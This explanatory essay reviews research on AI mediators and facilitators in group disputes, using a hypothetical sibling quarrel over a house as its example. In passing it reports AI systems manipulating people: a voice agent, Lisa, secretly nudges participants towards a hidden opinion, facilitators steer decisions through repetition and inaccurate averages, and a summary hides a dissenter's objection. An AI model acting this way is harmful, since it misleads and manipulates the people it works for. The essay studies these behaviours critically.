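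The accommodating parties in the simulations by Chen and colleagues show the opposite pattern. Nearly all of them accepted the proposal, and the judge scored them higher for consensus than parties with no particular style (75.5 against 71.0 out of 100), but their satisfaction was slightly lower (53.4 against 54.8). Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly while their needs go unmet. The satisfaction gap is small, and satisfaction is hard to judge, since even the legal experts who checked the ratings agreed only modestly with one another. Still, the result fits what Ana might feel if she said yes to keep the peace.

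Most of these mediations succeeded, whereas the best mediator in SoCRATES removed only a third of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues didn't exclude disputes that the parties could have settled alone, and they didn't run the same disputes without a mediator, so this difference doesn't show that the Chinese disputes had better mediators.

### Speaking too early

Models did poorly at finding the exact turn to step in during the intercultural conversations. Lee and colleagues put their accuracy below 33%, although the detailed results range from 11.3% for Phi-3.5-mini to 35.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Guessing would give about 17%. Five of the six models erred mainly by speaking too early, and they favoured the second to fourth turns regardless of what people were saying. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, usually erred by speaking too late. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made five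 of the six less accurate. All six, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, dated from around 2024 and were old by the time of publication.

Training on 1,503 sample conversations raised the accuracy of three small models to between 92% and 98%. The models could therefore learn the task, but it may be easier than it looks, because the speakers chat about neutral matters until they receive a hidden instruction to disagree. A trained model could succeed by spotting the abrupt change of subject, and a family quarrel about a house may never include one.

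Early remarks also distorted the measure of attitudes. If a model spoke before the hidden instruction arrived, the conversation continued without the conflict, so the speakers seemed tolerant and the model got credit for calming them. Gemma 2 9B's mistimed remarks scored 0.99 on average, while its well-timed ones scored 0.66.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, object to tests that accept only one turn as correct. They had 89 people chat in small groups, planning trips or discussing research, and then write 384 factual messages that could have helped. For each message, group members marked the ideal place in the conversation and the range of places they would have accepted. The members all chose the same ideal place for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one place that everyone accepted. A model that speaks one turn away from the test's correct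 answer may therefore still have spoken at an acceptable time.

Wang and colleagues gave 15 models the messages from real conversations, which were not disputes, and asked where each message belonged. The models still tended to speak too soon.

| | Models reading live | Models reading the whole conversation | Outsiders reading live |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a place some member thought ideal | 19.0% | 57.8% | 23.7% |
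| At a place some member found acceptable | 50.5% | 92.7% | 53.7% |
| Too early for every member | 46.4% | Rare | 39.7% |

The outsiders, who hadn't taken part in the chats, did only a little better than the average model and worse than the best one, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 32.8%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in not knowing what people will say next. But the models' reasoning added to it. Wang and colleagues found that 92.8% of the reasons the models gave for speaking were only about the message's relevance, and almost none were about whether a later moment might be better.

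An assistant that checks whether the group needs help before speaking may avoid some of these mistakes. *ProACT* (2026) describes an agent that first assesses whether the current turn calls for an intervention and stays silent if it doesn't. In tests with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this approach raised the judged appropriateness of the agent's behaviour from 65.2% to 89.6%. However, the agent could stay silent too often, and would be likely to do so when a group seems to be getting along, as the siblings do after Ana's "fine".

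Giving a hotel price too early is only a distraction, but mentioning Ana's objection too early could commit her to a fight she was still deciding whether to have. Mentioning it too late could leave Carla making plans for a sale that her sister opposes. An assistant helping the siblings would need to weigh these two risks, but it could pass a test of relevance without doing so.

### Whether simulated disputants behave like people

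All the benchmark scores for mediation depend on how the simulated parties react. Yun and colleagues tested their disputants by giving them different levels of emotional reactivity and asking people which of two conversations showed the more reactive party. For DeepSeek-V3.2, people chose correctly 87.2% of the time. This shows that a disputant told to be more reactive comes across that way, but not that it loses its temper, calms down or gives way as a person would.

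Chen and colleagues had legal experts compare 20 simulated mediations with versions written by other humans. The experts saw no difference on most points. But the human versions were reconstructions, because real mediations are confidential, so the comparison shows only that the simulations look the way lawyers expect a mediation to look.

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a simulated dispute between a buyer and a seller over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted the jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one, and each had posted a bad review of the other. Pairs of people had played the two roles in 248 conversations. Kwon and colleagues ran 250 conversations with each of four models and gave the models personalities that matched the range found among the people.

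| Who played the parties | Walked away without a deal | Average length in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 |

How hard a dispute looked could therefore depend on the choice of model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both roles, every dispute ended in a deal, so a mediator would have had no impasses to prevent. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than half ended without one.

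All four models also expressed more anger than the people did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet expressed more than twice as much, but it settled and never walked away. A mediator tested on it could therefore learn not to step in, however angry the parties get. The models' anger varied less between conversations than people's did. The comparison is limited, though, because the people were acting too, in a dispute that wasn't theirs.

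The other major check concerns how readily groups of models agree. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) started with 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, in which they had to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about the cards' letters and numbers. Shao replaced each person with a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that started from that person's answer, and let the copies discuss the puzzle.

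People in these groups often stayed silent, which makes the final answers hard to compare. Of the 45 human groups where everybody had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The models replaying them agreed 85.2% of the time in their ordinary mode and 95.6% in their reasoning mode. Convergence on the truth doesn't fully explain this agreement, because when Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74% of all the groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer.

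The other difference was that about a fifth of the people never posted a message, compared with 0.2% of the models. The disputants in SoCRATES speak in a fixed order and can't go quiet, so an assistant can't learn from them what to do when Ana stops replying.

Unlike a logic puzzle, most of the siblings' dispute has no correct answer. Shao also used models to replay the discussions of five classroom groups, 20 people in all, about the ethics of using AI in hiring. The models changed their opinions less readily than the people had. Five groups are far too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that simulated disputants always agree too easily.

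### What this does to the scores

Consensus gain compares two conversations between the same simulated parties, but this doesn't cancel out bias in the simulation. Suppose a mediator would raise the real siblings' consensus score from 0.25 to 0.40, a gain of 20%. If the simulated siblings are more agreeable and score 0.2 higher in both conversations, their score rises from 0.45 to 0.60. The mediator has added the same 0.15, but the gain is now 27% because there was less disagreement to remove. The distortion grows if the simulated siblings also accept a mediator's suggestions more readily than the real ones would.

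The bias could also run the other way if simulated parties cling to their values more than people do, because a mediator would then fail in disputes where real people might have listened. Yun and colleagues also kept only disputes that the simulated disputants couldn't settle alone, and real people might have settled some of those. The best mediator's 34.4% may therefore be too high or too low as a forecast for real disputes, and nobody has yet run the same disputes with people.

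Comparisons between mediators are more reliable. Yun and colleagues repeated part of the test on three mediators, with Qwen3-235B playing the disputants. The mediators' scores changed, but each kept much the same strengths and weaknesses, and extra parties and long histories still caused more trouble than cultural differences. Replacing the judge with Qwen3-235B only moved the average consensus gain from 25.9 to 26.5. The two judges agreed much less about timeliness, which is another reason to put little weight on that score.

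Both replacements were language models, so they may share habits that people don't have. If models express more anger than people, or rarely fall silent, swapping one for another won't reveal it. The finding that frequent remarks often achieve little is therefore better supported than any particular rule for when to speak. A developer could use these tests to rule out an assistant that interrupts on every third turn. But the developer would need tests with people, who can write "fine" and mean something else, to find out whether the remaining assistants would notice that Ana hasn't agreed.

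## What AI facilitators do to live group discussions

Several research teams have put AI facilitators into discussions between real people, who can go quiet, change the subject or ignore the facilitator. These experiments show how people respond to an assistant's messages, although none of the groups was a family deciding whether to sell a house. Much of what a facilitator writes is summary, and a summary can change what a group thinks it has agreed on.

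### Two summaries of the same messages

Suppose the siblings had each stated a view before the exchange about a valuation that ended with Ana's "fine". Ben wanted the house on the market by spring, Carla only when their mother needed a care home, and Ana said that their mother wants to stay and that she didn't see why they were discussing a sale. The assistant could sum up the whole conversation in either of two ways:

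> "You've agreed to have the house valued this month. Ben and Carla would both sell, and Ben suggests putting it on the market by spring. The main thing left to settle is the timing."

> "Ana doesn't want to sell and says your mother wants to stay. Ben would sell by spring, and Carla would sell only when your mother needs a care home. So far you have agreed only on a valuation this month."

The first summary contains no flattery, and only its last sentence is wrong. That sentence sounds right because the earlier ones leave out Ana's objection and their mother's wish, and combine Ben's and Carla's views into a majority for selling, although Carla's condition could delay a sale for years. The assistant also put the valuation first, so it looks like the first step towards a sale. The second summary puts the valuation last and presents it as the only thing settled.

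The assistant also repeated Ben's "by spring", which he had mentioned once. If the phrase appears in every summary, the siblings may argue about whether spring is too soon and forget that one of them doesn't want to sell at all.

A summary like this can hide a disagreement and even create an agreement. If nobody corrects it, the next message builds on it, and Carla may read only the summary when she catches up that evening. Ana now has to dispute the assistant's account as well as her brother's plan. The second summary isn't perfectly neutral either, because it puts Ana's view first, but each sibling could find their own position in it.

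### Strangers dividing a donation

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind experiments on live text chats. Groups of three strangers decided how to divide a donation between three charities. Each member chose a split alone, talked with the group for five minutes, then chose again alone. Every group did this three times, with different charities and a different kind of facilitation each time. The donations were real and totaled $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

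The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three small, fast models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Each had only a short instruction to help the group towards an exact split. The second experiment, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two facilitation strategies with having no facilitator. One facilitator mainly summarised, while the other looked for common faults in the discussion and mostly asked questions.

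The consensus score in the table is 100 when all three members choose the same split and 25 when they agree no better than chance.

| Second experiment, average per round | No facilitator | Summarising | Asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before the discussion | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Consensus after it | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
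| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in number of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator raised consensus significantly. The summarising facilitator wrote more than the three people combined. In the first experiment, Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote about five times as much as their groups. Haiku wrote much less and its groups talked slightly more, yet people liked it least.

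People still preferred having a facilitator, although the comparison is a little uneven because two of each group's three rounds had one. Many of those who preferred a facilitated round said it had included everybody, a reason nobody gave for preferring the round without a facilitator. But the facilitators didn't make participation more equal, as measured by how much the number of messages varied between members. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

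The illusion may be weaker than the phrase suggests. When people rated each round right after it ended, they felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one, so the sense of inclusion appeared mainly when they explained their preferences. Counting messages is also a crude measure. If the assistant posted the second summary instead of the first, the group would have a much better account of Ana's view, even though she would send no more messages.

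### How the facilitators moved the money

The facilitators changed some of the decisions. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when the facilitator asked questions and 3.8 points less when it summarised. Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and they made 18 comparisons, across nine charities and two facilitators. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation for these two results, since differences this large would each arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The shifts also tended to be larger for charities that people disagreed about more.

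After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues concluded that repetition was a main cause. Both facilitators had instructions not to introduce their own ideas, but they often restated splits that someone had mentioned, including unusual ones, which made those splits look like serious proposals.

In one chat from the first experiment, the group's options were two animal charities and one for orphans. A participant called Bear had chosen 40/40/20, and another, Alligator, had given everything to the animals but added, "I can definitely change". Gemini restated Alligator's choice as 50/50, with 0% for the orphans, and left out the offer to change. But it asked whether anyone wanted to keep something for the orphans. Nine seconds later, Bear offered to move to 50/50, and Gemini proposed 50/50/0 to the group. After Bear accepted, Gemini asked the other two by name to confirm. They did, and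 it announced a unanimous decision.

Nine seconds is short enough that Bear may already have been typing, and all three liked animals, so they could well have reached the same result on their own. Repetition also doesn't explain everything, because the larger shift away from the Global Fund for Women came from the facilitator whose main job was asking questions. Asking people to justify a split might favour causes that are easy to defend in a sentence, but the experiment didn't test that.

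GPT-5 mini went further and calculated compromises. It asked everyone for three numbers in a fixed order (rainforest, children, Sudan) and kept posting averages. A participant called Swan wanted 20% for the rainforest and 40% for each of the others, but typed "40-40-20", then added "20 for rainforest". Half a minute later, the facilitator posted a group average of 21/34/45, which still counted Swan as wanting 40% for the rainforest. With Swan's real preference, the average would have been about 14/34/52. The chat closed four seconds later, before anyone could correct the error.

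The same average counted another member's "accept" as that member's own proposal, so someone who accepts a compromise to move things forward pulls the next compromise towards it. If Ana accepted a sale in two years to keep the peace, an assistant working this way would use two years as her starting point from then on.

### Checking for agreement that comes too soon

The facilitator that asked questions worked from a list of six common faults, each with a remedy. The faults were low effort, drifting off the topic, uneven participation, getting stuck between two options, talking past one another, and agreeing too early or without giving reasons. In the last case, according to the instructions, a group's "decisions settle fast to avoid friction". The remedy for this was to bring out one reason, confirm that the agreement was real, or invite a quick look at an alternative. After reading the latest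 messages, the model had to name the most prominent fault, choose a remedy and decide whether to speak. If it was unsure, it was to stay silent.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to an instruction for handling Ana's "fine". An assistant following it might ask, "Is that a yes to selling, or only to finding out what the house is worth?"

The model reported premature or unexplained agreement more often than any other fault (636 times, or 38% of all faults reported). It usually chose to check whether the consensus was real. These were the model's own judgments, and many of the agreements may have been sincere, since most groups were close to agreement before they started talking.

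The check had no clear effect on the consensus score, but a facilitator doing its job would lower that score by finding out that Ana hasn't agreed to a sale. People made the experiment's final splits alone and could go back to what they really wanted, which offers some protection against false agreement. They still had a reason to match the others, because agreement gave their group more influence over the money.

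The summarising facilitator's instructions were more mixed. They allowed the group to finish by recognising a stable disagreement and told the model to name tensions neutrally. But one sample reply was "Seems like fairness and effectiveness matter to everyone". In the siblings' chat, a remark like that would be true but wouldn't help them decide what to do with the house.

### How far the charity results carry

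The experiments found that facilitators didn't raise consensus, but the evidence for this is limited. Without a facilitator, the median score after a discussion was already 100, so about half of those rounds had no room for improvement. Participants also had only five minutes to talk, which allowed about 15 messages. That was enough to compare three sets of numbers but not to explore why someone cared about a cause. The experiments also didn't compare the models with human facilitators.

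The incentive makes the results harder to apply to a quarrel. A participant who cared about orphans could do more for them by accepting a smaller share and gaining influence than by holding out, but Ana gains nothing by agreeing to sell her home. Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators may help more where interests really conflict or people know different things. Facilitators may also steer groups more in those cases, since they tended to move the money most where people disagreed most. The siblings might at least want a facilitator, because participants who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer having none.

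AI facilitators seem to help when a group has to find a correct answer. In a November study, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 32.6% of groups without a facilitator chose the right candidate, compared with 56.5% (26 of 46) under each of the two kinds of AI facilitation tested. The size of the benefit is uncertain, with the odds of a correct decision somewhere between 1.15 and 6.28 times as high with an AI facilitator.

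An earlier experiment suggests a possible reason. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found that AI facilitators got groups to share more facts. The AI facilitators addressed a particular member in 68% of their messages, for instance to point out that the group hadn't heard from that person, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Such prompting could help the siblings choose a care home, because one of them may know about the night nurse. It's less obviously useful when Ben is keeping quiet about his debt on purpose.

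### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator avoids live discussion altogether. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that collects people's opinions privately and writes a statement for the whole group. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. They tested it in 2023 on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works in five steps:

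1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and keeps the winner. It repeats this to produce several statements.
3. The members rank those statements, and the system returns the overall winner to them.
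4. Each member privately writes a criticism of it. The system then drafts, selects and offers revised statements in the same way.
5. The members rank the revisions and choose between the best original and the best revised statement.

The method for combining rankings is designed so that several near-identical drafts can't split the vote. Unlike an ordinary assistant that tries to please whoever is asking, the system counts every member's predicted ranking equally. But the procedure aims at endorsement, so it could reward a statement that everyone accepts because it has little content.

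To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues had one person in each of 75 groups act as mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than professionals. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. Members also preferred statements revised after criticism to the originals about two-thirds of the time. In a further experiment, statements written with the criticisms did better than statements written without them, which confirmed that the criticisms made the difference.

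The groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question, which would be 60 points in a group split 80 to 20, grew by about eight points. In the first set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions, without a group statement, didn't move closer together. Groups showed signs of the same convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come more from the procedure than from the AI.

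### Whether the minority keeps its place

A group can become less divided because its minority gives in. To measure the minority's influence on the statements, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree", then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had on where the group statement fell. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the round of criticism gave the minority somewhat more influence than its share of the group.

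People's own views more often moved the other way, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore be represented fairly in the text and still lose supporters. That may be healthy if the majority had the better arguments, but the data don't show whether people were persuaded or gave way. A statement's position on a line between two views also doesn't show whether it includes the minority's reasons. A summary could place the siblings halfway between selling and keeping the house without mentioning that Ana lives there.

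*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the minority had influence only on average across the experiments. A particular minority could still have none, so the paper proposes a voting rule that would guarantee it some influence over the result.

Other critics object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 critique by Volpe, which argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, writing that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a "settled disagreement", and that a statement can reflect a range of opinions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system could also be instructed to highlight where people disagree. *Habermolt*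 (2026) explains that Pol.is, an older online tool, groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, which maps their disagreement instead of producing a single text.

Another criticism is that the participants never spoke to one another. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human side of deliberation. In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the system's developers accept that people may build less trust and empathy this way, and say that nobody yet knows how much this matters when a group carries out its decisions. They also warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements. But they report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

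*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially those already sceptical of AI. The participants hadn't seen what such a system writes.

The siblings could use the procedure to draft a shared statement, and Ana could use the private criticisms to say what she left out when she said "fine." But one of the siblings may have to move once they endorse a paragraph about the house, whereas the British participants could endorse a paragraph about the voting age without giving anything up.

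### When AI agents join the group

An assistant can also affect a group's agreement without acting as a mediator. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, published in September 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents took part as ordinary members. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a description game. In each round, members paired up at random, and each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape as their partner. The more similar their sentences, the more they earned. The players knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

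| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | 0.725 |

With a few agents, the group converged slightly better than people alone, and the agents mostly adapted to the humans. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, neither side fully adapted and agreement was worse. At three-quarters, the group converged strongly again, but on the agents' way of describing the shape. People had tended to describe it as a thing in a scene, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the agent-led description used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

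Human members agreed with the final description less when agents dominated than when there were few of them. They were reluctant to copy a partner they took for an AI, except in the group with the most agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the exception to conformity. The agents had started with similar wording and changed it little, so their wording came to look like the group's.

The pattern needs to be replicated before the exact proportions can be relied on, because each share of agents was tested in only one group of 24, and the group with 75% agents had just six people. The drop in agreement seen with the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, disappeared when a smaller Qwen model supplied a third of the members. The players also had no opposed interests, since both partners earned more by matching.

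Still, AI agents could easily make up a large share of a family chat. If each sibling brought a personal assistant, half the members would be agents. If all three assistants started calling the sale "the next step", Ana would hear the phrase from three apparently separate sources, even though nobody in her family had chosen it.

### Where the assistant sits

How readily people challenge an assistant depends partly on where they meet it. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, had 18 pairs of friends, partners or colleagues hold three video discussions with Lisa, a voice agent built on GPT-4o. The researchers gave each participant a starting opinion. They also secretly gave Lisa an opinion and had it nudge the participants towards that opinion.

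In one discussion, Lisa sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak without being asked. In another, it waited at the edge until somebody invited it in. In the third, each person could consult it only in a private room, where it couldn't hear the main conversation.

During the discussions, people disagreed openly with the agent, Lisa, and when one partner did, the other often joined in. Partners also protected each other. One participant noticed that Lisa kept taking his or her side, worried that the partner would feel crowded out, and began supporting the partner's ideas. But politeness limited how much people pushed back. They invited Lisa to speak whenever the conversation flagged, and some were gentler with it than they would have been alone because their partner was watching.

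Being able to send the agent away was of limited help. Most pairs who invited Lisa to the table left it there even when it annoyed them, and removing it sometimes led to a discussion about why. Ana might likewise put up with an unhelpful assistant in the family chat if muting it meant a second argument with Ben.

In the private rooms, people rarely argued with Lisa, because they could leave. They also missed some of its nudges. One participant asked about cooking together as a way of building kinship. Lisa praised the idea, then shifted to tracing where each ingredient came from, which suited its hidden aim. Another pair had agreed on cultural experiences but came back from their rooms talking about trade.

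The private rooms also made people more competitive. In one pair, one person asked Lisa how to win their partner over, and the partner asked for an argument that would "destroy their reasoning". People then reported mainly the points that helped them, and sometimes presented the agent as on their side when it may not have been. Ben could do the same after a private chat.

The study can't separate the effect of Lisa's position from that of the controls, because both changed together. The opinions were assigned, the pairs got on well, and Lisa, unlike an ordinary assistant, was instructed to push a hidden view. When Johnson and colleagues asked how much Lisa had influenced the final decision, the answers didn't differ significantly between the three arrangements. Its influence may have been similar in all three, but people couldn't have counted a nudge they hadn't noticed.

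## Protecting dissenters and what they say in private

The pairs who argued openly with Lisa, the voice agent, risked little by doing so. Objecting to a manager, or to relatives who have a say in where you live, can be much riskier.

Whether someone speaks up depends on how likely the objection is to change the decision, how much they would gain if it did, and what they would risk by raising it. Ben and Ana could feel equally strongly about whether to sell the house, yet only Ben might say so, because Ana risks more. Ben risks an unpleasant evening if he objects to keeping it. Ana needs her siblings' goodwill to go on living there, and if she objects to selling, Ben may answer that she has lived there rent-free for years.

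A group like this looks more united than it is because the person with the most to lose says the least. Asking her in front of everybody may make things worse. If the assistant asks, "Ana, are you happy with a sale?", she has to either face the consequences of objecting or say yes, and her siblings could then cite that yes as much clearer consent than "fine".

### Who sees what

An assistant can try to help in three ways. It can play devil's advocate, arguing against the group's favoured view to test it. It can take a member's objection in private and put it to the group in the assistant's own words. Or it can help each person think the matter through alone before the group meets.

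| What the assistant does | What the dissenter does | What the others see |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the dissenting case | Nothing, unless she wants to join in | A counterargument from the assistant |
| Passes on a private objection | Writes to the assistant privately | The objection, reworded by the assistant |
| Helps each person think alone | Answers its questions privately | Only what she later decides to say |

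If the assistant argues the case itself, disagreement looks normal, which may make it less risky for Ana to add her own. If it passes on her objection, hiding who objected is meant to protect her from the consequences. Reflecting in private may give her a better argument, but she still has to voice it herself and take the consequences.

### Seniors, juniors and an AI that disagrees

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the first two designs on 96 people in Korea. They formed 24 groups of four and randomly assigned three members of each to be seniors and one to be a junior. The groups discussed by text chat whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe candidate with a proven record, and the junior's favoured a bolder choice. The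 juniors believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect their pay, although everyone received the same amount.

Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half it did the same, but the junior member could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The senior members didn't know about this channel. Lee and colleagues kept the AI's own counterarguments because, if it had posted only when someone wrote to it, each post would have revealed that a member disagreed.

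The table shows the juniors' average answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and how much they wrote. Psychological safety is the feeling that you can disagree without suffering for it. Marginalisation is the feeling that the group has pushed you aside.

| Juniors only | No AI | AI argues | AI argues and passes on messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalisation | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
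| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the AI only argued, the juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied, but no safer. When it also passed on their messages, they wrote more but felt worse on all three measures. The increase in writing was not significant under a stricter statistical test. A developer who measured only how much juniors contributed would have picked the design the juniors liked least. The seniors' answers hardly differed between conditions.

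The two designs looked much alike to the seniors, since in both an AI raised objections. They often ignored these objections. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one told the researchers. This did the junior little harm if the AI had thought of the objection itself. But a junior who had written the objection saw the group ignore her own opinion, and she couldn't defend it without revealing that it was hers. One junior reported having expected the opinion to get more recognition when the AI presented it, and feeling intimidated when it didn't.

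The private channel was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI and wait for its next turn, and the group might have moved on by then. One complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal. Another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

Neither design gave the juniors much power, as groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest two changes, which they didn't test. Groups would have to acknowledge a counterargument before closing a decision, for instance by having each member write a short reply. Whoever wrote a private message could also check the AI's wording and choose when it appears.

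Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, and they defended opinions the researchers had assigned them. An employee with a real objection and a real manager might value the hidden channel more, or trust it less. Still, the experiment shows that hiding who raised an objection can also take away its influence.

It also deceived the seniors, who thought they were reading a program's opinion when they were sometimes reading a colleague's. Several participants said they might have paid more attention to a message from a person. Telling the seniors "a member of this group has asked me to raise this" would have been honest, but with only one junior present, they could have guessed who it was. In the siblings' chat, a message saying "one of you doesn't want to sell" would immediately identify Ana.

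### What a devil's advocate can do for Ana

An assistant could raise the same issue without relaying anything. Before the siblings book a valuation, it might ask, "If you did sell, where would the people who live there now go?" The question follows from facts all three know, so it doesn't expose Ana. Answering it is also easier for her than raising the subject herself.

Acting as a formal devil's advocate might hurt Ben's sister. If the assistant argued badly for keeping the house, Ben could refute the argument and believe he had answered her case. The assistant also shouldn't invent opposition where the evidence is clear. Disputing the care-home fees just because all three siblings accept them would create false balance.

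*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, the study in which AI help raised the share of correct hiring decisions, offers some evidence that public challenges bring out more information than private ones. After each new message, GPT-5 rated how helpful it would be to send a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or a devil's advocate message. It sent the highest-rated option if that option scored above 70 out of 100. In some groups everyone saw these messages, while in others each member had a private facilitator.

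Groups without AI mentioned an average of 1.7 facts about the best candidate that only one member had known. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3, and groups with private facilitators 1.9, which is too close to 1.7 to count as an improvement. The difference between the shared and private versions could also be due to chance, and the experiment can't separate the devil's advocate from the summaries and prompts. Nor did anybody in these groups have power over anybody else. What it does suggest is that a challenge needn't break a group up, because groups with either kind of AI were more likely to end up unanimous. (In the hidden-profile experiments, real dissent also improved decisions.)

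### Thinking alone before the group meets

Part of Ana's difficulty may be that she hasn't worked out what she wants to say. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether an AI could help with that. They had 1,173 Americans, in groups of three, discuss one of three disputed policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

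Before the discussion, everybody spent seven minutes alone. Some talked to Gemma 4, an open Google model instructed to stay neutral. Its questions covered what they thought, what they knew rather than assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered much the same questions in writing without an AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Nobody else in the group saw what a person had told the AI.

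Li and colleagues then scored the discussions on an index of reason-giving, respect for others and their arguments, and attempts to find agreement. Groups that had talked to the AI averaged 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and about 62% of them scored above the median video group. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement.

The benefit came from the 303 groups whose members disagreed beforehand, where the difference was 0.38. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the three kinds of preparation led to similar scores. That is encouraging for the siblings, who disagree. But the index measures the quality of what people say, so it can't detect an objection that somebody keeps to herself. The participants were also anonymous strangers who couldn't punish one another, and reflection wouldn't change the consequences Ana would face for speaking. Gemma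 4 also did the scoring, and it could favour the style of argument it had encouraged, although checks against another model and human readers gave consistent results.

Private reflection could also remove a disagreement before the group hears it. About 14% of the people who talked to the AI switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral during those seven minutes, compared with 6% of those who watched the video. If Ana changed her mind in private, Ben and Carla would never learn what her objection had been. By the end of the discussions, though, people in all three conditions had changed their opinions by about the same amount and in the same directions, so the AI seems to have made these changes happen earlier without adding to them.

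The opposite risk is that the assistant makes each person more certain. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a system that prepares one party for a mediation in a private conversation. GPT-4o asked the questions, and a second copy of the model checked each message before it was sent. In the first experiment, 38 students prepared to negotiate with two fictional flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to a professional mediator.

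Trust in the mediator rose in both groups, but 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. Students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterward (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important (down 0.36). The checking model had rejected only 2.6% of the messages, because each affirmation was harmless on its own.

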